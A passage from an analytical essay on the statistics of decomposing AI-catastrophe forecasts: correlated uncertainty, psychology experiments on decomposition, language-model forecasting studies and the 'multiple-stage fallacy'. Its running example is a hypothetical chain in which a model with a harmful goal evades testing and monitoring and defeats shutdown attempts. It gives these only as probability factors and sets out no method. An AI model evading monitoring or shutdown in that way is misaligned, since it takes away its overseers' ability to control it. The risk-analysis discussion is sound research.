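| 0.2 or 0.6 | 1.25 | 2.6 | 12.8 |
| 0.1 or 0.7 | 1.56 | 4.7 | 44 |

The error is negligible with two steps and modest uncertainty, because no one would claim that much precision for an AI forecast. But with eight steps and the wider uncertainty, the forecaster reports 0.07% when the correct answer is 2.9%.

Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. A reactor may have several pumps of the same type, and analysts often estimate how likely each is to fail from a single pool of data on similar pumps. If that data overstates the pumps' reliability, the error affects every estimate in the same direction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, calls this the state-of-knowledge correlation in its 2017 guidance and warns that analysts who ignore it will underestimate both the average risk and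 the uncertainty around it. *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), published by the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, explains how to handle it in a Monte Carlo simulation. On each run, analysts should draw one failure rate and use it for every pump of that type, instead of drawing a new rate for each.

Suppose the factors are small probabilities with lognormal uncertainty, they are fully correlated, and the logarithm of each has variance v. The average of their product is then the product of their averages multiplied by e^(v × the number of pairs of factors). For example, if an analyst knows each pump's failure probability to within a factor of 3, with 90% confidence, the average probability that two pumps both fail is 1.6 times the product of the averages. For three pumps, it is 3.8 times. If she knows the failure probabilities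 only to within a factor of 10, those figures become 7 and about 360.

In models of whole reactors, the effect is usually much smaller. EPRI reports that the effect raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10% in several sample models. Choi (2017) explains in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification* that the effect is smaller because core damage can happen in many ways, most of which don't involve several parts with shared data, and because data from the particular plant reduces the reliance on pooled data. The effect can still be large for specific accidents, such as those that require several valves to rupture at once.

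A single chain of steps towards an AI disaster is more like the valve accident than the whole reactor. Every factor lies on the same route, and much of the uncertainty about each comes from the same few unknowns. Forecasters also have no equivalent of plant data to help them separate the factors.

The NRC adds that ignoring the correlation can lead analysts to leave out accidents altogether. Analysts drop sequences whose estimated frequency is below some cut-off, so they may drop a sequence only because ignoring the covariance made its estimate too low. Similarly, a forecaster who examines only AI scenarios estimated above 5% would discard the four-step chain, estimated at 2.6%, even though its real probability is 12.0%.

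### Which way the bias goes

The product of averages is too low if the covariance terms sum to a positive number and too high if they sum to a negative one. Many unknowns about AI affect several factors in the same direction. Rapid gains in capability would make models more dangerous, leave less time to test them and give governments less time to react. Weak institutions would make careless testing, poor monitoring and slow responses more likely.

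If neither p nor q ever falls as the shared cause increases, their covariance cannot be negative. When two worlds are drawn at random, the one with more of the shared cause has p and q at least as high as the other's, so the difference in p times the difference in q is never negative. The average of that product over all such pairs is twice the covariance.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies this result to AI models that write software and AI models that check it. It averages over programming tasks rather than a forecaster's beliefs, but the algebra is the same. The average rate of undetected flaws is the writer's average flaw rate times the checker's average miss rate, plus the covariance of the two rates. Some tasks are hard for both the writer and the checker, so the covariance tends to be positive.

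Measurements support his claim about the sign. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 48 versions of a program, all written by AI agents, on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected if they had failed independently.

Ghanem also hypothesizes that the covariance will be larger if the writer and the checker come from the same model or were trained on the same data. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, tested a similar idea on a two-stage system that sorts network traffic into categories and then identifies the type of attack. Across six language models and two datasets, the errors at the two stages had an average correlation of about 0.3. The correlation was no higher when one model did both stages than when different models did them, which suggests that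 it came from the difficulty of the samples. This is evidence against a large effect from sharing a model, but only for one kind of task, and the six models may have been trained on much the same data.

In an earlier version of the experiment, Li found a much higher correlation because the second stage's label just renamed the first's. Forecasters can make the same mistake by splitting one step into two that mean nearly the same thing, such as "safeguards fail" and "the model evades its safeguards".

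Covariance is negative when something that raises one factor lowers another. For example, visible danger may prompt precautions. Suppose the risks from AI are equally likely to be visible early or to stay hidden. If they are visible, models often misbehave, and the chance that one attempts serious harm is 0.6. But the misbehavior has led developers to build strong safeguards, so an attempt has only a 0.1 chance of succeeding. If the risks stay hidden, the chance of an attempt is 0.2, and its chance of succeeding is 0.5 because nobody has prepared.

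The average chance of an attempt is 0.4 and the average chance of success is 0.3, which multiply to 12%. The true probability is the average of 0.6 × 0.1 and 0.2 × 0.5, which is 8%, so the covariance is −4 percentage points. The chain rule gives the same result. An attempt is three times as likely in the world with visible risks, so if one occurs, there is a 75% chance that we are in that world. The chance of success given an attempt is then 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2, and multiplying this by the 0.4 chance of an attempt gives 8%.

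Engineers can create negative covariance on purpose by combining methods with different weaknesses. If one checker misses 30% of memory errors and 10% of logic errors, another does the reverse, and the two kinds are equally common, each misses 20% overall. Together they miss 3%, compared with the 4% expected if their misses were independent. Ghanem credits the general result to Littlewood and Miller, who showed in 1989 that deliberately varied designs can do better than independent ones.

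In a long chain, the factors cannot all be strongly negatively correlated with one another, though they can all be strongly positively correlated. If the first factor is high when the second is low, and the third is also high when the second is low, then the first and third are high together. Among four factors, the average correlation between pairs can be as high as 1 but no lower than −1/3. Rapid progress, which makes several steps more likely, may also leave people too little time to take precautions against the danger they see.

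### All fail or any fails

An event is conjunctive if every step must happen and disjunctive if any one of several is enough. Positive correlation makes conjunctive events more likely and disjunctive events less likely. Li illustrates this with two steps that each fail 5% of the time. Their failures have a correlation of 0.298, the average he measured in one set of tests. The four-step example shows the same pattern if we treat its steps as safeguards that each fail with an average probability of 0.4.

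| | If failures were independent | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps at 5%: both fail | 0.25% | 1.67% |
| Two steps at 5%: at least one fails | 9.75% | 8.33% |
| Four safeguards at 40%: all fail | 2.6% | 12.0% |
| Four safeguards at 40%: at least one fails | 87.0% | 66.8% |

The correlation concentrates failures in fewer runs without changing how many to expect. In 10,000 runs of the two-step system, there will be about 1,000 failures either way. If they are independent, about 950 runs have one failure and 25 have two, so 975 runs have at least one. With the correlation, about 666 runs have one failure and 167 have two, so 833 runs have at least one.

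The effect of correlation on risk depends on the system. Li's system gives a wrong result if either stage fails, so it benefits from correlation. But correlation raises the risk for a developer who relies on several layers of safeguards, any one of which could stop a disaster. Multiplying the layers' average failure rates then underestimates that risk. A pessimist can make the opposite error by listing many routes to catastrophe and combining their probabilities as if they were independent, which overestimates the total risk if the routes share a cause.

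A positive correlation between every pair of steps isn't enough for the rule to hold. Li constructs two systems of three steps in which each step fails half the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.08. In the first system, failures mostly come in twos, and at least one step fails 73% of the time. In the second, they mostly come singly or all three together, and at least one step fails 96% of the time. If the steps were independent, that figure would be 87.5%. All three steps fail only 4% of the time in the first system, against 12.5% under independence. Such reversals can't happen if one shared cause pushes every step in the same direction and nothing else connects them.

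### When multiplying averages does no harm

Multiplying unconditional averages gives the right probability if the events don't influence one another and the forecaster knows the factors accurately, as with the rolls of two fair dice. It also works if only one factor is uncertain, because the known factors are constants and a constant has no covariance with the uncertain one. For example, if four safeguards fail independently and three have well-established failure rates, a forecaster can be very unsure about the fourth and still get the right probability by multiplying averages.

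Uncertainty about several factors need not bias their product if the uncertainty about each has a separate cause. How likely thieves are to steal a model depends mainly on the developer's security, while how easily a particular virus spreads depends on its biology. A forecaster who learned more about one would learn little about the other, so their covariance should be close to zero. Choi cites similar EPRI advice that analysts may use the point estimate directly if none of the accidents that dominate the result combines events with shared data. The point estimates have to be means, not medians or most likely values.

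The product can be unbiased even when both factors depend on the same variable, because the effects can cancel. Suppose AI capability is equally likely to turn out low, medium or high, and the chance that somebody attempts an attack is 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 respectively. The chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.3, 0.6 or 0.3, because medium capability mostly helps attackers while high capability helps defenders more. Both factors average 0.4. Multiplying the averages gives 16%, which is also the true probability of a successful attack, because the success rate rises and then falls by the same amount.

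Adding a third factor can end that kind of agreement. If the third factor, the chance that a successful attack kills many people, is also 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, the product of the three averages is 6.4%, but the true probability is 7.2%.

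## What experiments show about decomposed estimates

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested decomposition on questions whose answers they could look up. Typically, one group estimates a figure directly, another group estimates the factors, and the researchers multiply the factors. Decomposition has worked best on very large quantities that people know little about. Fewer researchers have tested it on probabilities, and the results are weaker.

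### Quantities people could look up

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) gave 151 Wharton School students up to five questions, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. They scored each answer by its error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. If the true value is 10, estimates of 2 and 50 both have an error ratio of 5.

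The students came in three groups of about 50, and half of each group answered the split version. In 13 comparisons, the split version had the lower median error in 11, tied in one and did very slightly worse in one. On the tobacco question, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the split ones. Splitting made almost no difference to estimates of the number of American families, which students could guess to within a factor of 1.4 without it.

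The evidence that splitting helps is stronger than the evidence for how much it helps. On the tobacco question, splitting cut the median error by a factor of 49 in the first group, 2.4 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The groups also received different instructions. People who split a problem may do better only because they think about it for longer. This is least likely to explain the third group's smaller gains, because Armstrong and colleagues told everyone in that group to use the full 15 minutes.

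The hardest question was how many handwritten postcards Philadelphia high schools sent to a radio contest. The answer was 66.5 million, and even when people split the question into factors, the median error ratio was about 150 or more. The original article misprinted the answer as 66.5 billion, and later papers repeated that figure without questioning it. MacGregor and Armstrong cite the misprint to show how little feel people have for numbers this large.

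MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988), in *Structuring Knowledge Retrieval*, tested 16 similar quantities and also found that splitting improved accuracy. MacGregor and Armstrong later reanalyzed those data and found that the benefit depended on the type of problem. On six problems where the answer had more than seven digits and people disagreed widely, splitting cut the typical error ratio from 99 to 3. On five problems with smaller answers and closer agreement, splitting raised it from 1.8 to 2.3.

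They had chosen the cut-off partly to divide the old problems evenly, so they tested the idea on new ones, in the experiment that included the wheat, immigrant and car-accident questions. They randomly assigned people to direct or split versions of ten problems. The table gives the average (geometric mean) error ratios.

| Quantity | True answer | Direct | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
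| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
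| Bushels of wheat produced worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting reduced the error for five of the six large quantities and increased it for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large quantities as "approximately a 20-fold improvement", but they got 20 by subtracting the split error from the direct error for each quantity and taking the median. Dividing the direct error by the split error gives a typical improvement of about 4.7-fold. On the small quantities, the error typically doubled. The gains for the coin, area, accidents and wheat are statistically clear, but the only clear loss is for immigrants.

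The immigrants problem failed the break-even rule because its parts were as hard to guess as the whole. One part was the population of the United States, which people got wrong by a median factor of about 2. A forecaster would normally look that up. Much of the practical value of splitting may come from turning a question with no published answer into several questions, some of which have one.

The researchers wrote the splits in nearly all of these tests. Armstrong and colleagues did ask 11 students to devise their own, and those students did worse than 11 others who received a ready-made split, though the difference could easily be due to chance. In *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment* (1989), Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic trained people to build splits for checking someone else's numerical estimate. The trainees learned to build complete and useful splits, but a wrong fact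 in one part could seriously bias the result.

MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, associates decomposition mainly with highly uncertain quantities, such as those in the millions or in unfamiliar units. It also warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors in the component estimates.

### Confidence and whole distributions

MacGregor and Armstrong also asked people how likely their answers were to be within 10% of the truth. People who estimated directly expected 38.9% of their answers to be that close, and 10.9% were. People who used the split version expected 32.6%, and 9.0% were. Splitting the question therefore narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy from 28.0 points to 23.6, a modest gain in calibration.

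The gain looks smaller as a ratio, since both groups expected to be right about 3.6 times as often as they were. People given the split version also rated their own knowledge lower on all six problems where researchers asked about it, so splitting may simply have made the task feel harder. Lowering every confidence rating by a few points usually makes people look better calibrated, because most are overconfident to begin with.

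Two experiments published in 1993 tested decomposition on whole probability distributions instead of single estimates, with conflicting results. *Divide and Conquer?*, by Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, found that it improved neither accuracy nor calibration. *The Use of Decomposition in Probability Assessments of Continuous Variables*, by Hora, Dodd and Hora, found that distributions built from parts were better calibrated than those assessed directly.

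The choice of questions may explain some of the disagreement. MacGregor and Armstrong note that Hora and his co-authors improved accuracy by splitting three quantities of at least eight digits, including the sales of a drugstore chain in Hawaii. Splitting usually helps with quantities that large. MacGregor and Armstrong also report that the people in Henrion's experiment found the parts easier to estimate than the whole. If so, splitting can fail even when the parts feel easier to estimate.

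The arithmetic is another reason to expect little from splitting here. Suppose someone's ranges are always half as wide as they should be in log space, so that her 90% ranges contain the truth only 59% of the time. If she multiplies five factors with independent errors, the range for the product is also half as wide as it should be, and it still contains the truth 59% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3 and she combines them as though they were independent, that falls to 42%. Splitting generally improves her calibration only if she is less overconfident about the parts than about the whole.

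### Events that need many steps

People's direct guesses of quantities are often far too low, but they tend to overestimate how likely an event is when they judge it directly and it requires several steps.

In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) had people choose between bets on drawing red marbles from a bag. Most people preferred a bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time, to a bet on a single red draw from a bag that was half red. The first bet has a 48% chance of winning (0.9⁷) and the second has a 50% chance. But they preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance. They had overrated the conjunctive event (all seven draws are red) and underrated the disjunctive one (at least one is red).

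Tversky and Kahneman later explained this as anchoring, in which people start from the probability of a single step and don't adjust it enough. The bets' probabilities differ by only two percentage points, so the choices show the direction of the error but very little about its size.

A stronger version of the error is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. The best-known example in Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) is Linda, a fictional woman whose description makes her sound politically active. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

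Forecasters made the same error. At a 1982 congress in Istanbul, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, to estimate probabilities for the following year. One group gave an average of 0.14% for a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other group gave an average of 0.47% for a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations both happening. The invasion supplies a reason for the suspension, which makes the combination more believable even though it is less likely.

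Some psychologists object that the tasks create the errors. *Bias in human judgement under uncertainty?* (Ayton and Pascoe, 1995) reviews the argument that researchers who report such biases have often used inappropriate tasks. A reader of the Linda problem might reasonably take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, since the other option mentions feminism. That reading is less plausible for the Istanbul forecasters, because each saw only one of the two events.

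Given these results, a direct estimate could be wrong when it is much higher than the product for the same event, though people often blame the multiplication. Suppose a forecaster reads a detailed story about the four-step disaster from the last section, in which a model with a harmful goal gets past testing, monitoring and attempts to shut it down. She estimates its probability at 25%, then multiplies her four separate answers and gets 2.6%. The story raised her first estimate, and ignoring the shared cause lowered the second. The right answer in that example was 12.0%, so neither estimate is a good check on the other.

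### Listing more ways for something to happen

How finely a forecaster describes each event also affects the estimate. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, with branches for the battery, the fuel system and so on, and asked how often each would be the cause. People who saw the full diagram assigned 7.8% of failures to "all other problems".

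The researchers then removed three branches that had received 39% between them. Everything on those branches now belonged under "all other problems", which should have risen to 46.8%, but a new group of people gave it 14.0%. They had mostly failed to think of causes that weren't on the page. Experienced mechanics made a similar error.

Tversky and Koehler (1994) built a general account of such results in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. If s(A) is the support for A, then

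judged probability of A rather than B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Spelling out the ways in which A could happen brings more evidence to mind, so s(A) rises although A itself is unchanged.

In one experiment, 120 Stanford students estimated the chances that a randomly chosen death had various causes. Those asked about "natural causes" gave an average of 58%. Others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the same kind of split raised the figure from 32% to 53%. Natural causes account for over 90% of American deaths, so splitting made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate.

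The same effect could change every factor in a chain. Suppose that "the safeguards fail" has a support of 2 in a forecaster's mind and "the safeguards hold" has 3, which gives a 40% chance of failure. Reading a list of ways for safeguards to fail might raise the first figure to 3 and her estimate to 50%, while reading a list of ways for them to hold might raise the second figure to 4.5 and lower her estimate to 31%. Over four such steps, her product could be 6.3% with the first kind of list or 0.9% with the second. A person who writes a decomposition for others to fill in can therefore influence the answer without choosing any of the numbers.

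For disjunctive events, the two findings imply opposite errors. A forecaster who lists five routes to an AI catastrophe and adds a line for "anything else" will probably give that line too little probability. But she may give each listed route too much, and if she estimates them separately, the total can exceed 100%.

### Split probabilities against direct ones

Few researchers have compared decomposed probabilities with direct ones. A forum post, *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that researchers had tested decomposed forecasts against a control group in "only a few cases". The successes cited in the review mostly involve time series, where forecasters estimate a trend and a seasonal pattern separately. That is quite different from multiplying the probabilities of a sequence of events.

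*The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability* (Wright, Saunders and Ayton, 1988) reports the closest test to multiplying probabilities to estimate AI risk. In the study, 36 people forecast real events, including compound ones. For the compound events, they gave direct probabilities and also the separate and conditional probabilities needed to calculate them. The calculated forecasts were no better than the direct ones in calibration or in separating likelier events from less likely ones.

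The study was small and its participants were untrained, but they gave conditional probabilities, so multiplying the wrong numbers doesn't fully explain the result. Wright and colleagues also expected people to do worse on compound events than on simple ones, but found very little difference. That is evidence against a large conjunction error in ordinary forecasting, or at least against one that appears on every question.

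Of the same 36 people, 29 were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds. Log odds are convenient for handling uncertainty about a probability near 1, but an analyst who wants to use them may do better to ask people for probabilities and convert the answers.

Kleinmuntz and his co-authors had more success with the weighted-average form of decomposition. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, they suggest that it helped their business students partly by making their answers less extreme. A weighted average always lies between the two conditional probabilities it combines, so it tends to pull an overconfident answer back towards the middle. Multiplying probabilities in a chain instead pushes the answer towards 0, because the product is lower than any of them (unless some are 0 or 1). The success with averages is therefore weak evidence that chains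 improve estimates.

People can also go wrong because they don't know how to use conditional probabilities. In *Structuring as an Aid to Performance in Base-Rate Problems*, Lichtenstein and MacGregor (1984) gave students problems that required combining evidence about a case with how common such cases are. Students without help ignored how common the cases were. A step-by-step procedure helped on the first problem but not on the second. A tutorial worked best, but after it only 42% of answers to the first problem and 31% to the second were within 10 percentage points of the correct answer. Many of the errors were arithmetic mistakes that a spreadsheet would prevent.

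### Language models as forecasters

Language models allow larger tests because they can answer hundreds of forecasting questions in several ways. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 prompts with a plain request for a probability, using 100 questions about events up to the end of 2024. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, all at least a generation behind the best models by the end of 2025.

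Prompting for event decomposition raised the Brier score (higher is worse) by 0.007, and prompting for a Fermi estimate raised it by 0.008. Prompting for decomposition over time lowered it by 0.008. None of these changes is statistically significant. The standard error for event decomposition is about 0.006, so the data are compatible with anything from a small benefit to moderate harm.

Event decomposition moved the forecasts further from 50%, to an average distance of 16.7 percentage points, compared with 13.4 for the plain request. The average forecast was almost the same, at 46.0% compared with 45.3%, so the prompt didn't produce the low probabilities that people often associate with splitting. The models forecast poorly with either prompt, with average Brier scores between 0.208 and 0.227, not much better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

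In a second experiment, which added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, one prompt written by superforecasters clearly made forecasts less accurate, raising the Brier score by 0.023. The prompt instructs the model to give odds for an event, think of two or three other statements that would make the event more or less likely if true, give new odds for each case, and then settle on a final answer.

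The prompt's design may be part of the problem. To combine conditional probabilities correctly, a forecaster needs to know how likely each condition is and what the probability would be if the condition were false. The prompt includes no step for estimating either, so a model that follows it ends up with several probabilities that it has no valid way to combine. Schoenegger and colleagues also found that prompting models to use explicit Bayesian reasoning made their forecasts worse, and they suggest that the models may have been imitating the form of such reasoning without being able to carry it out.

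*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result with newer models. For each of 500 questions about late 2025, an agent wrote three to five sub-questions informative about the main one. GPT-5 researched and forecast the sub-questions, and Gemini 3 Pro read all of this before forecasting the main question. Gemini's Brier score was 0.132, compared with 0.141 when it had only GPT-5's research on the main question.

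| What the model did | Models | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an event-decomposition prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B | +0.007 |
| Followed a Fermi-estimate prompt | The same four | +0.008 |
| Followed a time-decomposition prompt | The same four | −0.008 |
| Followed the conditional-odds prompt | The same four, o1 and o1-mini | +0.023 |
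| Read research and forecasts on sub-questions | GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | −0.009 |

When Bosse and colleagues resampled their questions 10,000 times, the sub-questions helped in 94.4% of the samples. That is good evidence that the whole procedure worked, but besides splitting the questions, it gave Gemini 3 Pro several times as much research to read, some of it gathered two days later. An equal amount of extra research on the main question might have helped as much.

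With the sub-questions, the part of Gemini 3 Pro's score due to miscalibration fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but the part that measures resolution, where higher is better, also fell, from 0.091 to 0.083. So the sub-questions made its probabilities more realistic without making it better at telling which events would happen. There was room for this correction because the models' forecasts were too high on average, at 37% to 42% across all 1,499 questions, when only 29% of the events happened.

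Many of those questions asked whether an institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, and the answer was almost always no. Bosse and colleagues attribute this to how slowly large institutions move. It is also what we would expect if models, like people, overestimate the probability of events that need several things to go right. However, no one in this experiment multiplied the sub-forecasts. Gemini 3 Pro used them as background information and was free to ignore them, so the experiment can't show whether multiplying them would have given better forecasts.

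All of this assumes that the sub-questions are the ones that matter. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify these sub-questions in advance. The researchers define a crux as a sub-question on which a model's separate attempts at the same forecast disagree, and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. They had models list the cruxes they expected, then compared that list with the questions on which repeated forecasts disagreed.

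To measure the match, they pooled the two lists, grouped questions that meant the same thing, and counted the share of groups with questions from both lists. For 59 college basketball games, which they forecast with GPT-5.4 nano, the share was 13.4%, while shuffling the labels at random would have given 39.2%. For 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the share was 39.9%, compared with 70.9% for random shuffling. GPT-5 nano forecast the Metaculus questions, and GPT-5.4 predicted the cruxes. Three open-weight models also had shares below the shuffled baseline on the basketball games.

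A score below the shuffle means the questions on the two lists were about systematically different things. For one game, the model predicted that the forecasts would depend on free throws, but one of the points on which the forecasts differed was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier match. Asking for more specific cruxes narrowed the gap by about a third.

This is a reason not to let a small model choose the factors for a decomposition unaided. But Reber and colleagues measured where forecasts disagree, not what determines the outcome. A model could miss every detail like the number of turnovers in a past match, which can be looked up and isn't a step toward a result, and still write a sensible chain. CruxBench, a separate benchmark they cite, comes closer to testing importance because it scores each crux by how much a prediction market moves once the answer is known.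 The best model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for choosing the time at random, so it did better than chance but not by much.

### From test questions to AI catastrophes

Splitting an estimate into parts has worked best for quantities like car accidents, where people have some everyday knowledge of the parts and can look up the rest. The parts of an AI catastrophe are mostly as unfamiliar as the whole. Nobody can look up how likely a future model is to evade monitoring, or how often an attempt to shut one down would fail. In that respect, estimating AI risk is more like the immigrants problem, where splitting made the error almost ten times as large.

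The test quantities also differ from AI risks because all six of the extreme ones were large numbers, while AI risks are probabilities. MacGregor and Armstrong count very small numbers as extreme too, such as the chance that an American will die of botulism next year, about one in 100 million. They expected splitting to help with such numbers but didn't test this.

The forecasting questions involve probabilities, but few are about rare events, and errors on those few barely change the Brier score. If an event has a true probability of 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%, her expected Brier score is worse by (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. That is less than a hundredth of the improvement that Bosse and colleagues measured from sub-questions. A method could therefore make every rare-event forecast ten times too high and still score almost as well in these tests.

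Counting enough outcomes would expose such an error. Among 500 similar and independent events, a forecaster who says 1% expects about five to happen, and one who says 0.1% expects that probably none will. Insurers and aviation regulators have records of that size for some kinds of accident. But tests of forecasts about loss of control over AI have to rely on nearer and more common events, such as whether a model passes a benchmark by a given date or whether a government passes a law within three months.

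## Do long chains of conditions understate a probability?

Some critics think that multiplying many conditional probabilities tends to give too low an answer, whatever the subject. In March 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named this the multiple-stage fallacy. He thinks people can make almost any event look improbable by listing the stages it has to pass through, giving each a probability and multiplying them.

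He gives three reasons. When people estimate the probability of a late stage, they adjust too little for the earlier stages having succeeded. They avoid probabilities close to 1, so each extra stage lowers the product, and a sceptic has a motive to add more stages. They also leave out routes that skip a stage.

### Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky's example was a forecast from August 2015, when the American election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia-style article on the idea, lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to survive: "free-for-all", "heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "winnowing", "delegate accumulation" and "endgame". Silver gave him at best a 50% chance of surviving each one, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%.

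By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's estimate of 50% for each of the remaining two implied a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) of passing both, but bettors on prediction markets put it at about 75%. Trump went on to win the nomination.

Trump's win is weak evidence against the method. A forecaster who gives 2% to each of 50 long shots should expect one of them to succeed, and Yudkowsky picked this case when the forecast was already going badly. Silver may also have believed the 2% first and written the stages to explain it. Morris (2016) reports in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* that Silver said his early percentages came from "subjective odds" and no formal model.

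Silver later suggested that he should have started at 10% to 12%. A reader of the poll analyst Sam Wang's blog traced this range to six or eight earlier candidates whom Silver considered similar, none of whom won. If every success rate seems equally likely beforehand, the next candidate's chance after n failures is 1/(n + 2), which is 12.5% after six failures and 10% after eight. Wang (2016) wrote in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* that the revision gave "the appearance of rigor, but not the substance", and doubted that Silver would have made it if Trump had lost.

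The markets' 75% is more useful than the final result because it can be compared with the 25% implied by Silver's last two factors. But bettors knew Trump's margins and which rivals had dropped out, as well as that he had passed four stages. If he had passed them narrowly, the price might have been 40%. Silver's 25% should have been an average over all the ways Trump could have passed four stages, while the markets priced only the one that happened. The gap suggests that Silver's later factors were too low, but it doesn't show by how much.

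A low probability at the start and a high one in March can both be right. Suppose there was a 90% chance that Trump was a protest candidate, with a 40% chance of passing each of the six stages, and a 10% chance that he was a real front-runner, with a 90% chance of passing each. His chance of passing all six would have been 5.7% at the start and 64% once he had passed four. *Multiple stage fallacy* also accepts that a low initial estimate may have been reasonable. It argues that the more likely mistake was to think that Trump would still have only a 50% chance at each remaining stage after passing four.

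Silver did raise his estimate as the race went on. Morris reports that Silver gave Trump a 12% or 13% chance in early January, before Iowa had voted. At least four stages were still to come, so Silver's original numbers implied a chance of no more than 6%.

### Avoiding numbers close to 1

Suppose each of six steps has a 95% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all six happen is then 74%. A forecaster who says 85% for each step because she wants to sound modest gets 38%. None of her answers looks bad by itself, since saying 85% when the right figure is 95% worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.01.

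Yudkowsky points out that the markets' figure for Trump's last two stages required something like 90% for one and 80% for the other. He thinks readers who had learned about overconfidence would have objected to both numbers beforehand.

He also attacked the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that people frozen after death will one day be revived. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman admits that his first version had this fault. It included so many catch-all categories for "other" problems that together they had a 75% chance of preventing revival. Ten such categories would reach that total with only a 13% chance each. Kaufman cut most of this from a later version.

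Hedging doesn't always lower the product, however. It pulls probabilities towards the middle, which lowers those near 1 and raises those near 0. If six steps each have a true chance of 20% and the forecaster says 30%, her product is about 11 times the true value. So hedging understates the probability of a chain only if most of its steps are likely.

Yudkowsky cites no data on how often people hedge, and calibration research suggests the opposite problem. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that most people are overconfident. If a forecaster gives each of six steps a 95% chance when the real chance is 85%, she reports 74% for the whole chain when the right answer is 38%. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly objected that he worried much more about people who trust flimsy models. Another replied that people who have heard about overconfidence may correct for it too much or too little, and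 are bad at judging which.

Forecasters can check for hedging by merging neighbouring steps and estimating the probability of the combined step directly. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, suggests doing this in his criticism of the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger listed five things that might save humanity from a superintelligent AI with harmful goals, and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones had failed.

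| What might save humanity | Chance that it does | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligence | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training gives it acceptable goals | 70% | 30% |
| Better alignment methods do | 70% | 30% |
| A near-miss leads people to shut it down | 60% | 40% |
| It is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

Multiplying the last column gives a 2.6% chance of catastrophe. Harms asks why ordinary training and better methods are separate stages, when both concern whether developers can give an AI acceptable goals. Together, the two 70% figures imply a 91% chance that developers can do this. Someone who accepts 70% for each stage might say only 75% if asked about all methods at once, which would raise the risk to 7.2%.

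### Imagining that the earlier steps happened

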